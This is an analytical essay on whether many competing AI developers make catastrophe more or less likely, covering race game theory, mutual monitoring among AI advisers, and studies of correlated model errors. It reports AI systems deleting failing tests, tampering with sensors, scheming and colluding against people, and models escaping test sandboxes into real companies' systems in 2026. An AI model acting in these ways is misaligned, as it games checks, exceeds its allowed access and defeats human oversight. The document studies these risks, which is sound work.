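The two arguments also differ if all AI systems share the same hidden fault. Additional draws from the urn then add little risk, but additional laboratories still make it more likely that one of them overlooks the fault and launches. The curse is therefore the stronger objection to decentralized development if systems from different developers turn out to be similar. It also fits Scott Alexander's story of the careless Dr. Amoral better than the urn does, because everyone's fate in that story depends on the person who worries least.

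### Racing between countries

Competition between governments is harder to restrain than competition between companies, because governments have no authority above them. One of the Forethought authors said in the discussion of their post that the US government might be able to regulate a race among American companies, but nobody could do the same for a race between the United States and China. A country that merged its companies into one project would end the race among them but might intensify the race between countries.

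*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the case for racing. It defines a country as racing if its main aim in developing AI is to reach AGI before others do. Such a country has a reason to avoid any rule that might slow its own developers and to try to slow developers elsewhere. Supporters of racing usually assume that AGI is feasible soon, that a rival is racing or soon will be, and that whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

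On this view, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting although both would be better off cooperating. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. So both race, and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had held back.

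They reject these payoffs. Racing raises the danger of losing control of AGI, which would hurt the winner as much as the loser, and being first might not bring complete domination. Holding back can therefore be a country's best choice as long as its rival is likely to hold back too. They accept that racing might be warranted against a rival that was certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible, and a country's own conduct influences what its rival does. They also point out that winning doesn't end the danger, because some of these risks could appear long after somebody builds the first AGI.

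If they are right, the outcome depends on trust, which is harder to maintain in a larger group. If each rival has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, a developer with one rival can be 90% sure that nobody else is racing. With nine rivals, it can be only 39% sure, so it has more reason to start racing as a precaution. Even the essay *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which warns at length against a single dominant project, accepts that decentralized development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

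Alignment researchers need powerful models to study, because results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones. If everybody slows down, alignment research may slow down as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as one of the main arguments for racing. It is a good reason to make capable models available to researchers, but a much weaker reason for many developers to build them in a hurry.

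Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers for a country that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may provoke a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. They see the first two as familiar from earlier arms races and the third as new. If humanity lost control of AI, everyone could lose, including the country that won the race.

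Rendall and colleagues' account of war complicates one result of the Armstrong model, in which teams that know more about one another take greater risks. They note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two countries could therefore go to war because each believed it was stronger. Countries also need to know something about each other's AI to check that an agreement is being kept. Secrecy might reduce the temptation to cut corners, but it would make both war and broken agreements more likely.

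### Signs of race pressure

Politicians and executives increasingly talk as if an AI race were under way. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Rendall and colleagues also quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and an August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, favours measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". But Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that a race to AGI had begun, though they defined a race strictly, as a contest in which speed is the main aim. Talk of a race may help to start one if each side thinks the other's slogans describe its plans.

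Company policies also show signs of competitive pressure. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organizers of a critical statement objected to this and accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals continue, so the race model predicts that a promise to do so will be hard to keep. This doesn't prove that competition was the only reason for Anthropic's decision.

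The *Pacing the Frontier* letter also suggests that developers feel pressure to hurry, since its signers' appeal to the government makes sense if they doubted that any one company could slow down alone. The signers see the competition from the inside, but their signatures are evidence of their opinions, not of how much testing companies have skipped. There is fairly good evidence of the pressure but little evidence of how much it has raised the risk of misalignment, so doubling p from 5% to 10% is still a guess.

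### "One good apple saves the bunch"

Hadshar gave two answers to the urn argument. She argued that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, so it isn't obvious that a second or third project makes things worse. She was also more worried about a misaligned AI with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. The commenter had argued, in effect, that one bad apple spoils the bunch. Davidson went further than Hadshar in reply and thought it equally plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch".

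He meant that one responsible developer could change what all the others do. It could find and share a way to align very capable AI, show by experiment that ordinary training tends to produce AI that seeks power, or work out good safety practices that other companies could afford to copy. If one company followed such practices and still made money, the others could not use cost as an excuse for not following them.

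The commenter estimated the chance that each achievement would meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe at about 75% for the alignment method, 30% for the experimental evidence and 20% for the safety practices. Competition was again the obstacle, because a company that shared its alignment method would be giving valuable property to its rivals. The commenter had seen little sharing of safety research that was useful in products. Davidson replied that a company could keep its method and still use an aligned AI to check whether other systems were aligned. It could also win customers by proving that its own AI was safe. The commenter doubted that even 500 people could check such a proof. Davidson thought 500 would be enough, because everyone else could rely on a regulator's judgement.

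Davidson wrote that there was almost no evidence that AI develops power-seeking aims by default, and he expected all developers to work much harder on the problem if strong evidence appeared. Researchers have since collected hundreds of cases of AI systems deceiving users or evading safeguards. These cases don't show that AI seeks power by default, so they aren't yet the evidence he had in mind. But they have made many people inside the companies more worried, and the main public response from those people was to ask governments for help. This fits the commenter's doubt that evidence alone would make competitors slow down.

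Davidson predicted that the world would be safer with five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than with a single project that had a two-in-five chance of solving it. The single project carries a 60% chance that the only powerful AI is misaligned, while the five projects are certain to produce two aligned systems and three misaligned ones. The disagreement is over whether aligned systems can protect people from misaligned ones. If they can, the five projects are much the better choice. If a single misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, the five projects make catastrophe certain, while the single project leaves a 40% chance of avoiding it.

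Davidson's example has exactly two successes, but a mixture is also the usual result if the five developers succeed or fail independently. If each has a 40% chance of success, all five succeed about 1% of the time and all five fail about 8% of the time. The other 91% of the time, at least one succeeds and at least one fails. Whether the successes or the failures then decide the outcome can't be determined from the number of developers.

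Davidson expected good apples to win by a large margin for the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AI was superhuman and could design weapons able to end the world. In a later reply, he said other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six.

Davidson and Hadshar's position is far from a defence of decentralized development. They called development centralized only if a single project trained the most capable models from scratch. Their suggestions for a world with several projects included a central body that would have to approve any significantly more capable AI before a company trained it. The urn commenter thought that rules this strict already amounted to centralization. Although the two sides disagreed about what to call it, both could accept a small number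 of developers who need permission to train a significantly more capable AI.

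## The case that many different AI systems would check one another

Altman assumed in his 2015 answer to Levy that most AIs would be on the right side. Some later arguments for decentralization are meant to hold even if most AIs are misaligned.

One of these appeared in August 2025, in a LessWrong forum discussion of *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants the world to stop developing superintelligent AI, which it expects to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. A commenter, Roko Mijic, replied that MIRI had misunderstood "how the world actually works".

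### Good conduct from selfish members

Mijic argued that the whims of one powerful agent rarely decide how the world goes, and that markets, bureaucracies, social networks and religions matter more than kings. He expected advanced AI to fit the same pattern, with dozens or hundreds of different designs, each running as thousands of copies or more. Many of these AIs would form competing firms. "Firms made out of misaligned agents can be more aligned than the agents themselves," he wrote, adding that an economy can behave better than the firms in it.

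The idea comes from Adam Smith, who observed that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest, not kindness. A baker who cares only about money still has to bake good bread, because customers can taste it and go elsewhere. Similarly, an AI that secretly had other goals might do honest work for years if that was its best way to get computing power and stay in operation.

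MIRI considers it essential to give an AI the right goals. Mijic answered that almost no human worker would meet that standard, because most people work largely for pay. He thought that pay often gives better results than devotion, and that charities can waste money or even do harm because they lack the constant feedback businesses get from paying customers.

However, Smith's baker behaves well only if customers can judge the bread and the baker can't simply rob them. An AI's customers may be unable to judge its work if it does things they don't understand, and a very capable AI might find robbery easier than trade. Mijic answered that AI advisers would help people judge, and that other AIs would stop the robber.

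### One offender among many

He illustrated the second answer with a cat food company. Suppose it stopped making cat food and staged a military coup, planning to own all the world's resources and then make as much cat food as it liked. Its rivals would win its customers by trying out new flavours. Governments and police forces, which specialize in preventing coups and start with far more resources, would probably defeat it. A misaligned AI firm would be in the same position, facing every other AI firm and governments with AI of their own. Nearly all of them would have an interest in keeping property safe.

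On this view, a misaligned AI is dangerous only if it is powerful compared with everything that would oppose it. Every large human society includes sociopaths and criminals, and many such societies are still safe and prosperous. The analogy to AI fails if attack is much easier than defense, because one criminal could then do more damage than any number of police could prevent.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion in *The Polarity Problem*. The paper compares a unipolar world, dominated by a single superintelligent AI, with a multipolar world, which has several of comparable power. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. In the unipolar world, humanity has about a 10% chance of a good outcome. In a multipolar world with many AIs, about 10% of them will be aligned and can advocate for people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is more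 likely to survive in the multipolar world. Even if few AIs are aligned, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics. If two superintelligent AIs were in conflict, human support might even decide which one won, so both would have a reason to seek it.

Whether the second world is safer depends on how many aligned systems it takes to protect people. If ten systems each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%, compared with 10% for a single system. The chance that at least two are aligned is 26%, and the chance of at least three is only 7%. So ten systems are safer than one if two aligned systems are enough, but more dangerous if it takes three. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" of aligned systems but don't say how large it would have to be.

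Their preference for many systems is tentative because they also acknowledge a danger that a unipolar world would largely avoid. Superintelligent systems might fight long, indecisive wars with one another, and humanity could be a "civilian casualty" even if many of the systems were on its side. If such wars were likely enough, people might do better to take a single gamble on one AI.

### Whether one system could pull ahead

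The cat food company fails because its opponents are stronger. An AI could avoid this by becoming much stronger than its rivals before they caught up. In most such scenarios, an AI improves itself, uses its new abilities to make further improvements, and so on. How far ahead it gets depends on how long its rivals take to reach the same point and how quickly its abilities grow in the meantime.

Suppose the runner-up is three months behind the leader and improves at the same rate. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the runner-up. If it doubles every week, the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. Nobody can measure general capability this precisely, but the example shows why a close race favours a multipolar world unless improvement is extremely fast. Developers now often need months to train a new frontier model, which makes weekly doubling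 hard. An AI that could improve itself without a full round of training might manage it.

A modest lead could still grow, because a stronger AI can earn more money, buy more computers and use them to become stronger again. In strategy games such as Civilization, the largest empire likewise usually grows fastest and ends up conquering everyone. This happens less often when several people play against one another, because the weaker players see the threat and combine against the leader. If strengths simply added up, an AI 1.4 times as strong as each of its rivals could defeat any one of them but would lose to two together.

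This is a good argument that one system might fail to dominate the others, but a weaker one that people would be safe, because a coalition of AIs formed to contain the leading system would be protecting its own members. People would benefit directly only if some of those members were working for them, or if the AIs needed human support.

### Learning from mistakes

Engineers rarely get a new technology right the first time. If the first very powerful AI will dominate everything that comes after it, its developers have only one chance to align it. In a world of many comparable systems, a badly aligned AI might do only limited damage before people shut it down or better systems replaced it. Developers could then find out what went wrong and improve the next one.

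The recent history of AI supports this argument. In 2015 almost nobody foresaw that the leading systems would be language models, which learn by predicting text. Researchers then would almost certainly have failed to devise a method for aligning GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, without seeing any of its predecessors. Developers instead found methods that worked reasonably well by trying them on earlier models. That took several generations of models, but one careful company could have built them all. Many developers, however, try a greater variety of methods than one would, and when one system goes wrong, the others can limit the damage.

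A world without a single winner would also give developers less reason to rush. A company that finished a few months late would lose some customers but wouldn't have to live under a rival's AI forever. In the Armstrong model of racing, this is lower enmity, so the leader could be more cautious.

MIRI replies that some alignment problems don't appear in systems too weak to do serious harm, so developers would have to solve them on "the first critical try". In the discussion under *The Problem*, a commenter who took MIRI's side compared this to raising a dragon in a city. Experience with a baby dragon is useful only if the same methods work once the dragon is strong enough to burn the city down. It makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up. The commenter argued that having a hundred dragons with a hundred owners, each convinced that his dragon will serve him,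 doesn't help either. At some point the dragons as a group become strong enough to destroy the city, and nobody has tested them at that strength.

A critic of MIRI's argument accepted that no test could remove all the risk, but saw no reason to think the methods would probably fail. The critic argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there, so anyone who claims that an alignment method will stop working when AIs become able to take over has to explain what changes at that point and why it matters. A third commenter contrasted cars with satellites. Crash tests are informative because the cars on the road are nearly identical to the tested ones, whereas satellite engineers can test every component in a vacuum chamber but can't remove gravity from the test.

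MIRI's defender suggested that two dozen things might change between the safe stage and the dangerous one. If people noticed earlier signs of twelve and foresaw another six, six would still take them by surprise. The defender also pointed to a failure that had already appeared, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models deleted tests that their code had failed instead of fixing the code. The critic replied that if developers solved such problems and then increased the models' capability slowly, the solutions would probably still work after a tenfold increase in effective computing power. The critic was describing what careful, gradual development could achieve, but MIRI's defender doubted that any company would develop AI that way.

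The critic had left out the hundred dragons to keep the discussion simple, so the commenters never settled whether having many systems helps. It would help if the dragons matured at different times and the first to attack was still weak enough that the others could stop it. The city would then survive the attack and be warned. But a cautious dragon would wait until it could win, and might wait for others to join it.

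### The danger of a single controller

Defenders of decentralization also argue that centralized control has a much worse record. In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, warns that governments have long cited threats, some of them real, to justify taking away people's freedoms. There were many Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, when politicians and employers persecuted suspected communists. The National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed its mass surveillance. Barak writes that, in hindsight, the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. He expects the pursuit of perfect safety from AI to fail as well, and to take away people's liberty.

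Barak works on AI safety and accepts that the risks are real. He wants developers to invest in safeguards and judge both the risks and the safeguards by evidence. But he doesn't want the government, a safety-conscious company or a well-behaved AI to be in charge. Amodei has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and Barak asks who would rule that country. Amodei has also suggested, with many reservations, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources among people. To Barak this looks like a benevolent dictatorship, in which AIs treat people as parents treat children. He writes that a model's character, however good, can't replace the democratic process.

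Barak's model for a better future is the personal computer. In the 1960s computers were huge machines that many on the American left associated with the military. Hobbyists in the 1970s thought small, cheap computers could free people, and their work led to the Apple II. Barak admits that AI is moving the other way, since developers make it more capable by using more data, electricity and computing hardware in ever larger data centres. He thinks AI will become concentrated by default, but that people can still prevent this through their institutions and laws. He also doubts that a temporary concentration of power would lead to a decentralized future, because violent revolutions so often end in authoritarian rule.

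The historical examples are strong evidence that people exaggerate what security requires and that emergency powers are easy to abuse, but they are weaker evidence about misaligned AI. Americans can conclude in hindsight that the surveillance wasn't worth it, because their country could survive the threats it was meant to stop. That judgement applies to AI only if a society could also survive the worst alignment failures.

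Mijic went further than Barak and considered most safety policies harmful. He argued that slowing AI down might let whoever moved first build up a large advantage, and that centralizing it could produce a police state under "some 21st Century Stalin" who had promised protection from bad AIs. He preferred narrow measures against particular dangers, such as engineered pathogens, and otherwise wanted AI to spread through the economy. He thought that the more AIs relied on the same laws and property rights as people, the harder it would be for them to set up a separate system that excluded people. He added that this depended on a slow takeoff, without runaway self-improvement and with diminishing returns to greater intelligence.

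### Advisers that report one another

One commenter under MIRI's essay thought many people on the forum underrated Mijic's argument, but rejected it partly because the competing AIs might be copies of a few scheming models. Two copies of an AI that wants only to make paperclips have no reason to compete, because each is equally satisfied if the other makes them. Firms and markets restrain their members because the members want different things. That restraint wouldn't work if they shared an aim and were inclined to collude.

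Mijic accepted that this could happen but said that MIRI hadn't made that argument. He compared it to a like-minded group of people getting control of hiring at a company, recruiting only their own kind and draining the company's value. He said the remedy would be to identify the models that scheme together and exclude them from the economy. He thought this would be fairly easy because moderately coordinated schemers usually scheme "early and often". That is plausible for careless schemers, but excluding them would leave patient schemers in the economy.

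The critic's other reason was that people might be unable to control AIs far more intelligent than themselves, even with the help of other AIs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an example. Developers train a model to predict what a set of cameras will show, then search for actions that lead to good predicted footage. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may contain the information that the cameras are no longer reliable, but the developers need a way to extract it.

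Mijic replied that before AI became that intelligent, people would have "Guardian Angel AIs" to represent their interests, as lawyers and financial advisers do now. Customers would learn only slowly and imperfectly which advisers were honest, but as long as they had a choice, they would choose honest ones more often.

The critic asked how people could choose between two AIs that agreed on everything people could check but disagreed about something people couldn't check. Another participant doubted that this was possible, arguing that if two AIs predict different results in five years, there must be an earliest time at which their predictions differ. People could find that time by asking for predictions at the halfway point, then halfway again, and so on, and then test which AI was right. The critic answered that the AIs might agree about everything checkable within three months and still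 disagree about what an action would lead to after five years.

That answer shows that the method can find the earliest possible test but can't make it come early enough. Suppose two advisers disagree about whether to let a new AI run a country's power grid, but both predict that the first three years will go well. If the decision is hard to reverse by then, the test comes too late.

Mijic said that AIs would build up track records and reputations, as language models were already doing, and that people could eventually check the vast majority of claims, though checking would take some resources. He didn't think the remaining problem was "particularly bad". Reputation works well when people ask similar questions many times and can tolerate some wrong answers, but less well against an adviser that is honest until a single lie would be decisive.

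Another commenter asked whether the advisers would have to be either truly aligned or better off serving people than exploiting them. Mijic answered that either would do, or a mixture. He then described an arrangement that might work even if every adviser hated the person it served. The advisers would all watch one another, and if one moved against the person, at least some of the others would report it with proof and receive a reward. The person would delete the offender and punish any adviser that had provably kept quiet. Mijic wrote that the person would be safe as long as the advisers found it hard to coordinate.

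The advisers need to be different from one another. Suppose one of ten advisers starts a plot, and each of the other nine has an independent 20% chance of reporting it. The plot stays secret only 13% of the time. If the nine are copies that always make the same choice, it stays secret 80% of the time. The arrangement also needs people who can understand the proof, give the reward and delete the offender. Advisers that planned to seize power together might easily promise one another more than any human reward.

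Near the end of the exchange, the critic said that scheming among AIs with shared aims would be much worse than scheming among humans, especially if the AIs were much smarter. Mijic answered that a group's ability to coordinate matters only relative to that of its opponents. He said factions would still compete for power, but they would now be made up of both people and AIs. He didn't know whether that was better or worse than a contest among people alone. The critic had agreed that Mijic's position deserved consideration, but still thought the dangers of AI takeover and concentrated human power called for different policies.

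### Whether AIs would combine against people

Other commenters focused on how hard it would be for AIs to coordinate. One summarized the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who thinks that superintelligent systems would find cooperation much easier than people do. Two AIs might be able to inspect each other's decision procedures and confirm that each would keep a bargain. They could then agree to respect each other's property and take what belongs to humans. The commenter thought this was the main point of disagreement, and that Yudkowsky would be far more optimistic if coordination turned out to be as hard for AIs as it is for people.

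Mijic compared this to a conspiracy of lawyers and accountants. They write everybody's contracts, so in theory they could write one that gave them everything, but in practice they limit competition in their professions and charge high fees, which is safer and much easier to organize. He also thought AIs built from today's kinds of neural networks were extremely unlikely to be able to give each other the guarantees that Yudkowsky's theory requires. Someone replied that lawyers would be far more dangerous if they outnumbered everyone else by several million, thought faster and had military supremacy.

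A group can also obey the law among its own members while robbing outsiders. One commenter pointed out that white Americans did this for generations under slavery, in a society that otherwise had strong property rights. The arrangement lasted because the dividing line was easy to see and the people on one side had the power to enforce it. The line between humans and AIs would be at least as clear. Mijic replied that alliances seldom follow such lines neatly. Germans and Englishmen fought each other even though they barely differed, and both sides looked for allies among more distant peoples. His example shows that AIs might divide into hostile groups with people on both sides, but slavery shows that this isn't guaranteed.

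AIs might not need to break the law. Another commenter expected very intelligent firms to take nearly everything from people through manipulative advertising, small print and lobbying. The commenter cited the English enclosures, in which landowners took over common land and left many country people without a living while the economy grew. An opponent replied that living standards later rose for every class. The commenter answered that this was little help to the people who had lost their land, most of whom stayed poor until they died. Mijic agreed that elites with AI might do something similar, but considered it a very different danger from a war between AIs and humans.

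The most far-reaching objection to the market analogy is that people might have little to offer AIs. One commenter argued that capitalism has been good for people partly because employers couldn't replace them with something faster, better and cheaper. Animals have had no such protection, since their labour is worth little and people want their land. Mijic answered that pensioners and rich people who don't work still keep their property. Others said this is because workers expect to grow old themselves and people who can't work often have relatives who care about them. AIs would have neither reason to respect people's property unless somebody had given them some concern for people.

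Mijic conceded that a world run by AIs could exclude people from property rights, as human society excludes farm animals, but thought it would be very hard to reach that point step by step from today's laws. This is a serious argument while AIs depend on human customers, courts and power stations, but it is less reassuring about a later time when they no longer do.

### What the case depends on

Many AI systems can restrain a misaligned one only if they have different aims. Many copies or brand names aren't enough, because a hundred companies selling the same few models provide little more protection than the few developers that trained them. Experiments are needed to measure how much systems from different developers differ.

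The argument also requires secret cooperation among AIs to be difficult, yet it relies on AIs combining against a dangerous leader. If they can do that easily, they may be able to cooperate just as easily against people. This conflict is less severe if honest cooperation is easier than conspiracy. A coalition that people support can use courts, contracts and publicity, while conspirators have to trust one another in secret. Researchers have begun to test whether AIs expose or protect one another.

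The systems must also be comparably strong, or the strongest can ignore the rest. Comparable strength is more likely if the race to develop AI is close and self-improvement is slow. But the measures that keep a misaligned AI from overpowering its rivals would also keep an aligned AI from removing the misaligned ones, so people might have to live with both kinds for a long time.

Enough of the systems must also be trustworthy. Markets and mutual monitoring reduce the number needed, since a selfish system can still do good work and report a rival. Some trustworthy systems are still needed, because somebody has to judge the reports and act on them, and people will increasingly need AI to help them do it. Enough systems must also remain trustworthy over time, but competition may favour those that spend less effort on human interests.

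## Whether AI systems from different developers fail in the same ways

AI systems can check one another only if some of them notice what others miss. In the earlier example of advisers watching for a plot, nine independent advisers would probably expose it, but nine who always made the same choice would be no better than one.

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. A correlation measures how closely two systems' errors go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they match perfectly. If n checkers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their pooled verdict carries about as much information as the verdict of

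n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent checkers.

| Average correlation | Worth of 3 checkers | Worth of 10 checkers | Worth of 100 checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, no number of checkers is worth more than two independent ones. This limit applies when people average or count the checkers' verdicts. If any single checker can raise the alarm, reliability depends instead on how often all of them miss the same fault.

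### Why rivals may build similar systems

The big language models all learn from large parts of the public internet, so they pick up many of the same mistakes and popular beliefs. Most also use the same basic design, the transformer. Developers then train them further on people's ratings of their answers, and raters at different companies probably prefer similar answers.

Some developers also train their models on a rival model's outputs. This practice, the distillation that Amodei wanted governments to stop, can pass on a model's faults along with its skills. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines AI systems that write and test software, adds that companies evaluate their models on the same standard tests. A fault that those tests don't detect can therefore survive at every company.

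Commercial pressure also pushes developers toward the same failures. Companies sell to much the same customers, who notice slow or unhelpful answers sooner than hidden faults. If competition leads all of them to shorten their safety testing, they are likely to skip the same slow and expensive parts.

These are reasons to expect similar failures, but they don't show how similar the failures are. Three studies measured this in different ways.

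### Similarity beyond chance

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how much models agree beyond what chance would produce given their accuracy.

Two models that each answer 70% of a set of ten-option questions correctly would both be right on 49% of the questions if they were independent. They would both be wrong on another 9%, and would give the same wrong answer on one in nine of those, which adds 1%. They would therefore agree on 50% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, they are halfway between chance and complete agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. Independent models score 0, and a negative score means that the models disagree more often than they would by chance. The full measure also accounts for the probability each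 model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues used this similarity measure to compare 130 openly available models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets, and in all 14 subjects that one of the sets covered. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so the trend doesn't seem to arise merely because the questions better models get wrong are harder.

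The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. In one comparison, the basic versions of a Falcon model and a Llama model, from different developers, had a similarity of 0.04. The instruction-trained versions had a similarity of 0.17, perhaps because the developers used similar training examples. A Falcon model with a different design, called Mamba, had a similarity of only 0.07 to the same instruction-trained Llama model. Goel and colleagues think design matters less than training, but it made a noticeable difference among these few models.

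In a test of how similarity affects checking, nine models judged the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, even after allowing for their accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a stronger Llama model 67%, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. A checker that makes the same mistakes as the system it inspects will tend to approve those mistakes.

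### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If two models each pick at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they agree a third of the time.

When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on a leaderboard of 71 models, compared with 33% by chance. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer raised the rate by only about 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger.

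Kim and colleagues estimate that on the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 13.5 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average than if both were average. On the larger leaderboard, the difference was 5 points. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

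But random guessing is a low standard of comparison. Examiners write wrong options to be tempting, so two good students working separately might choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and that better models may be more likely to choose them. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the questions, but a checker that chooses the same wrong answer still fails to correct it.

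Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, where an applicant misjudged by one employer should still have a chance with others. Each of 20 employers used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, even when the employers used different models. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% would have gotten none. Some applicants may have deserved rejection, so this gap also overstates the models' shared errors.

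### Forecasts from three companies

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from three rival companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to each estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A forecast's error is the probability minus the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. A 70% forecast therefore has an error of +0.7 if the outcome is "no" and −0.3 if it is "yes".

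The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, with an average of 0.77. The average was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro estimates that the three models together were worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, and the formula above gives 1.2. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

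The human figure comes from a 2014 study that used different questions. The measure also makes forecasters look alike whenever an event surprises them all. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, because each would be wrong by +0.5 on every "no" and −0.5 on every "yes", even though they shared no false belief about the events. The 0.77 therefore reflects both shared misjudgements and shared surprise, and the gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks.

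The direction of the errors is better evidence of a common fault. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Across five topics, their biases also resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT came out. Five topics are too few to prove much, but if models learn their biases from human writing, human checkers would be less independent of the models than one might hope.

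### Newer models and exceptions

AI models have improved greatly since the ones in these three studies came out, but models from different developers still make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time on one set of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors by frontier models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as errors by Google's Gemini models (0.40).

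Weaker models added more variety, which favours open weights. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised that to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and a majority vote of the mixed group was slightly less accurate than a vote of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number of independent judges measures how much information the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be.

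Pairwise comparisons can also understate how often all models fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%, and some of the problems may have been too hard for every model. Still, even a system that needed only one correct model would have failed on those 17 problems.

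Greater ability doesn't always make models' errors more alike, and two studies run against the trend that Goel and colleagues found. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found that the errors of the two best, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different models tended to fail on the same inputs, but that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways.

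Low correlation on one task therefore doesn't guarantee independence on another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring correlation directly, and again whenever a developer updates a model. It also cites an experiment in which combining different models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as independence would predict. This partial gain could still be worthwhile when missing a fault has serious consequences.

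### The security-test incidents of 2026

Answering exam questions and making forecasts are very different from acting against people's wishes. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google came closer to that when they entered the real systems of outside organizations during security tests. These incidents are separate from the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) gives the fullest account, describing four cases involving four different Claude models. Each model had to find hidden information in a fictional company's systems. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. In August, CBS News reported in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* that Meta blamed a similar mistake by Irregular, an independent testing company.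 Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

The incidents had a common cause outside the models. Irregular, which had also built the tests that Claude escaped, confirmed to Sabin that the same security issues lay behind the Gemini incidents and those at other labs. One contractor's mistakes thus caused correlated failures at several competing developers, and having more developers doesn't prevent this if they all hire the same tester. But the incidents are weak evidence that the models share a disposition to break out.

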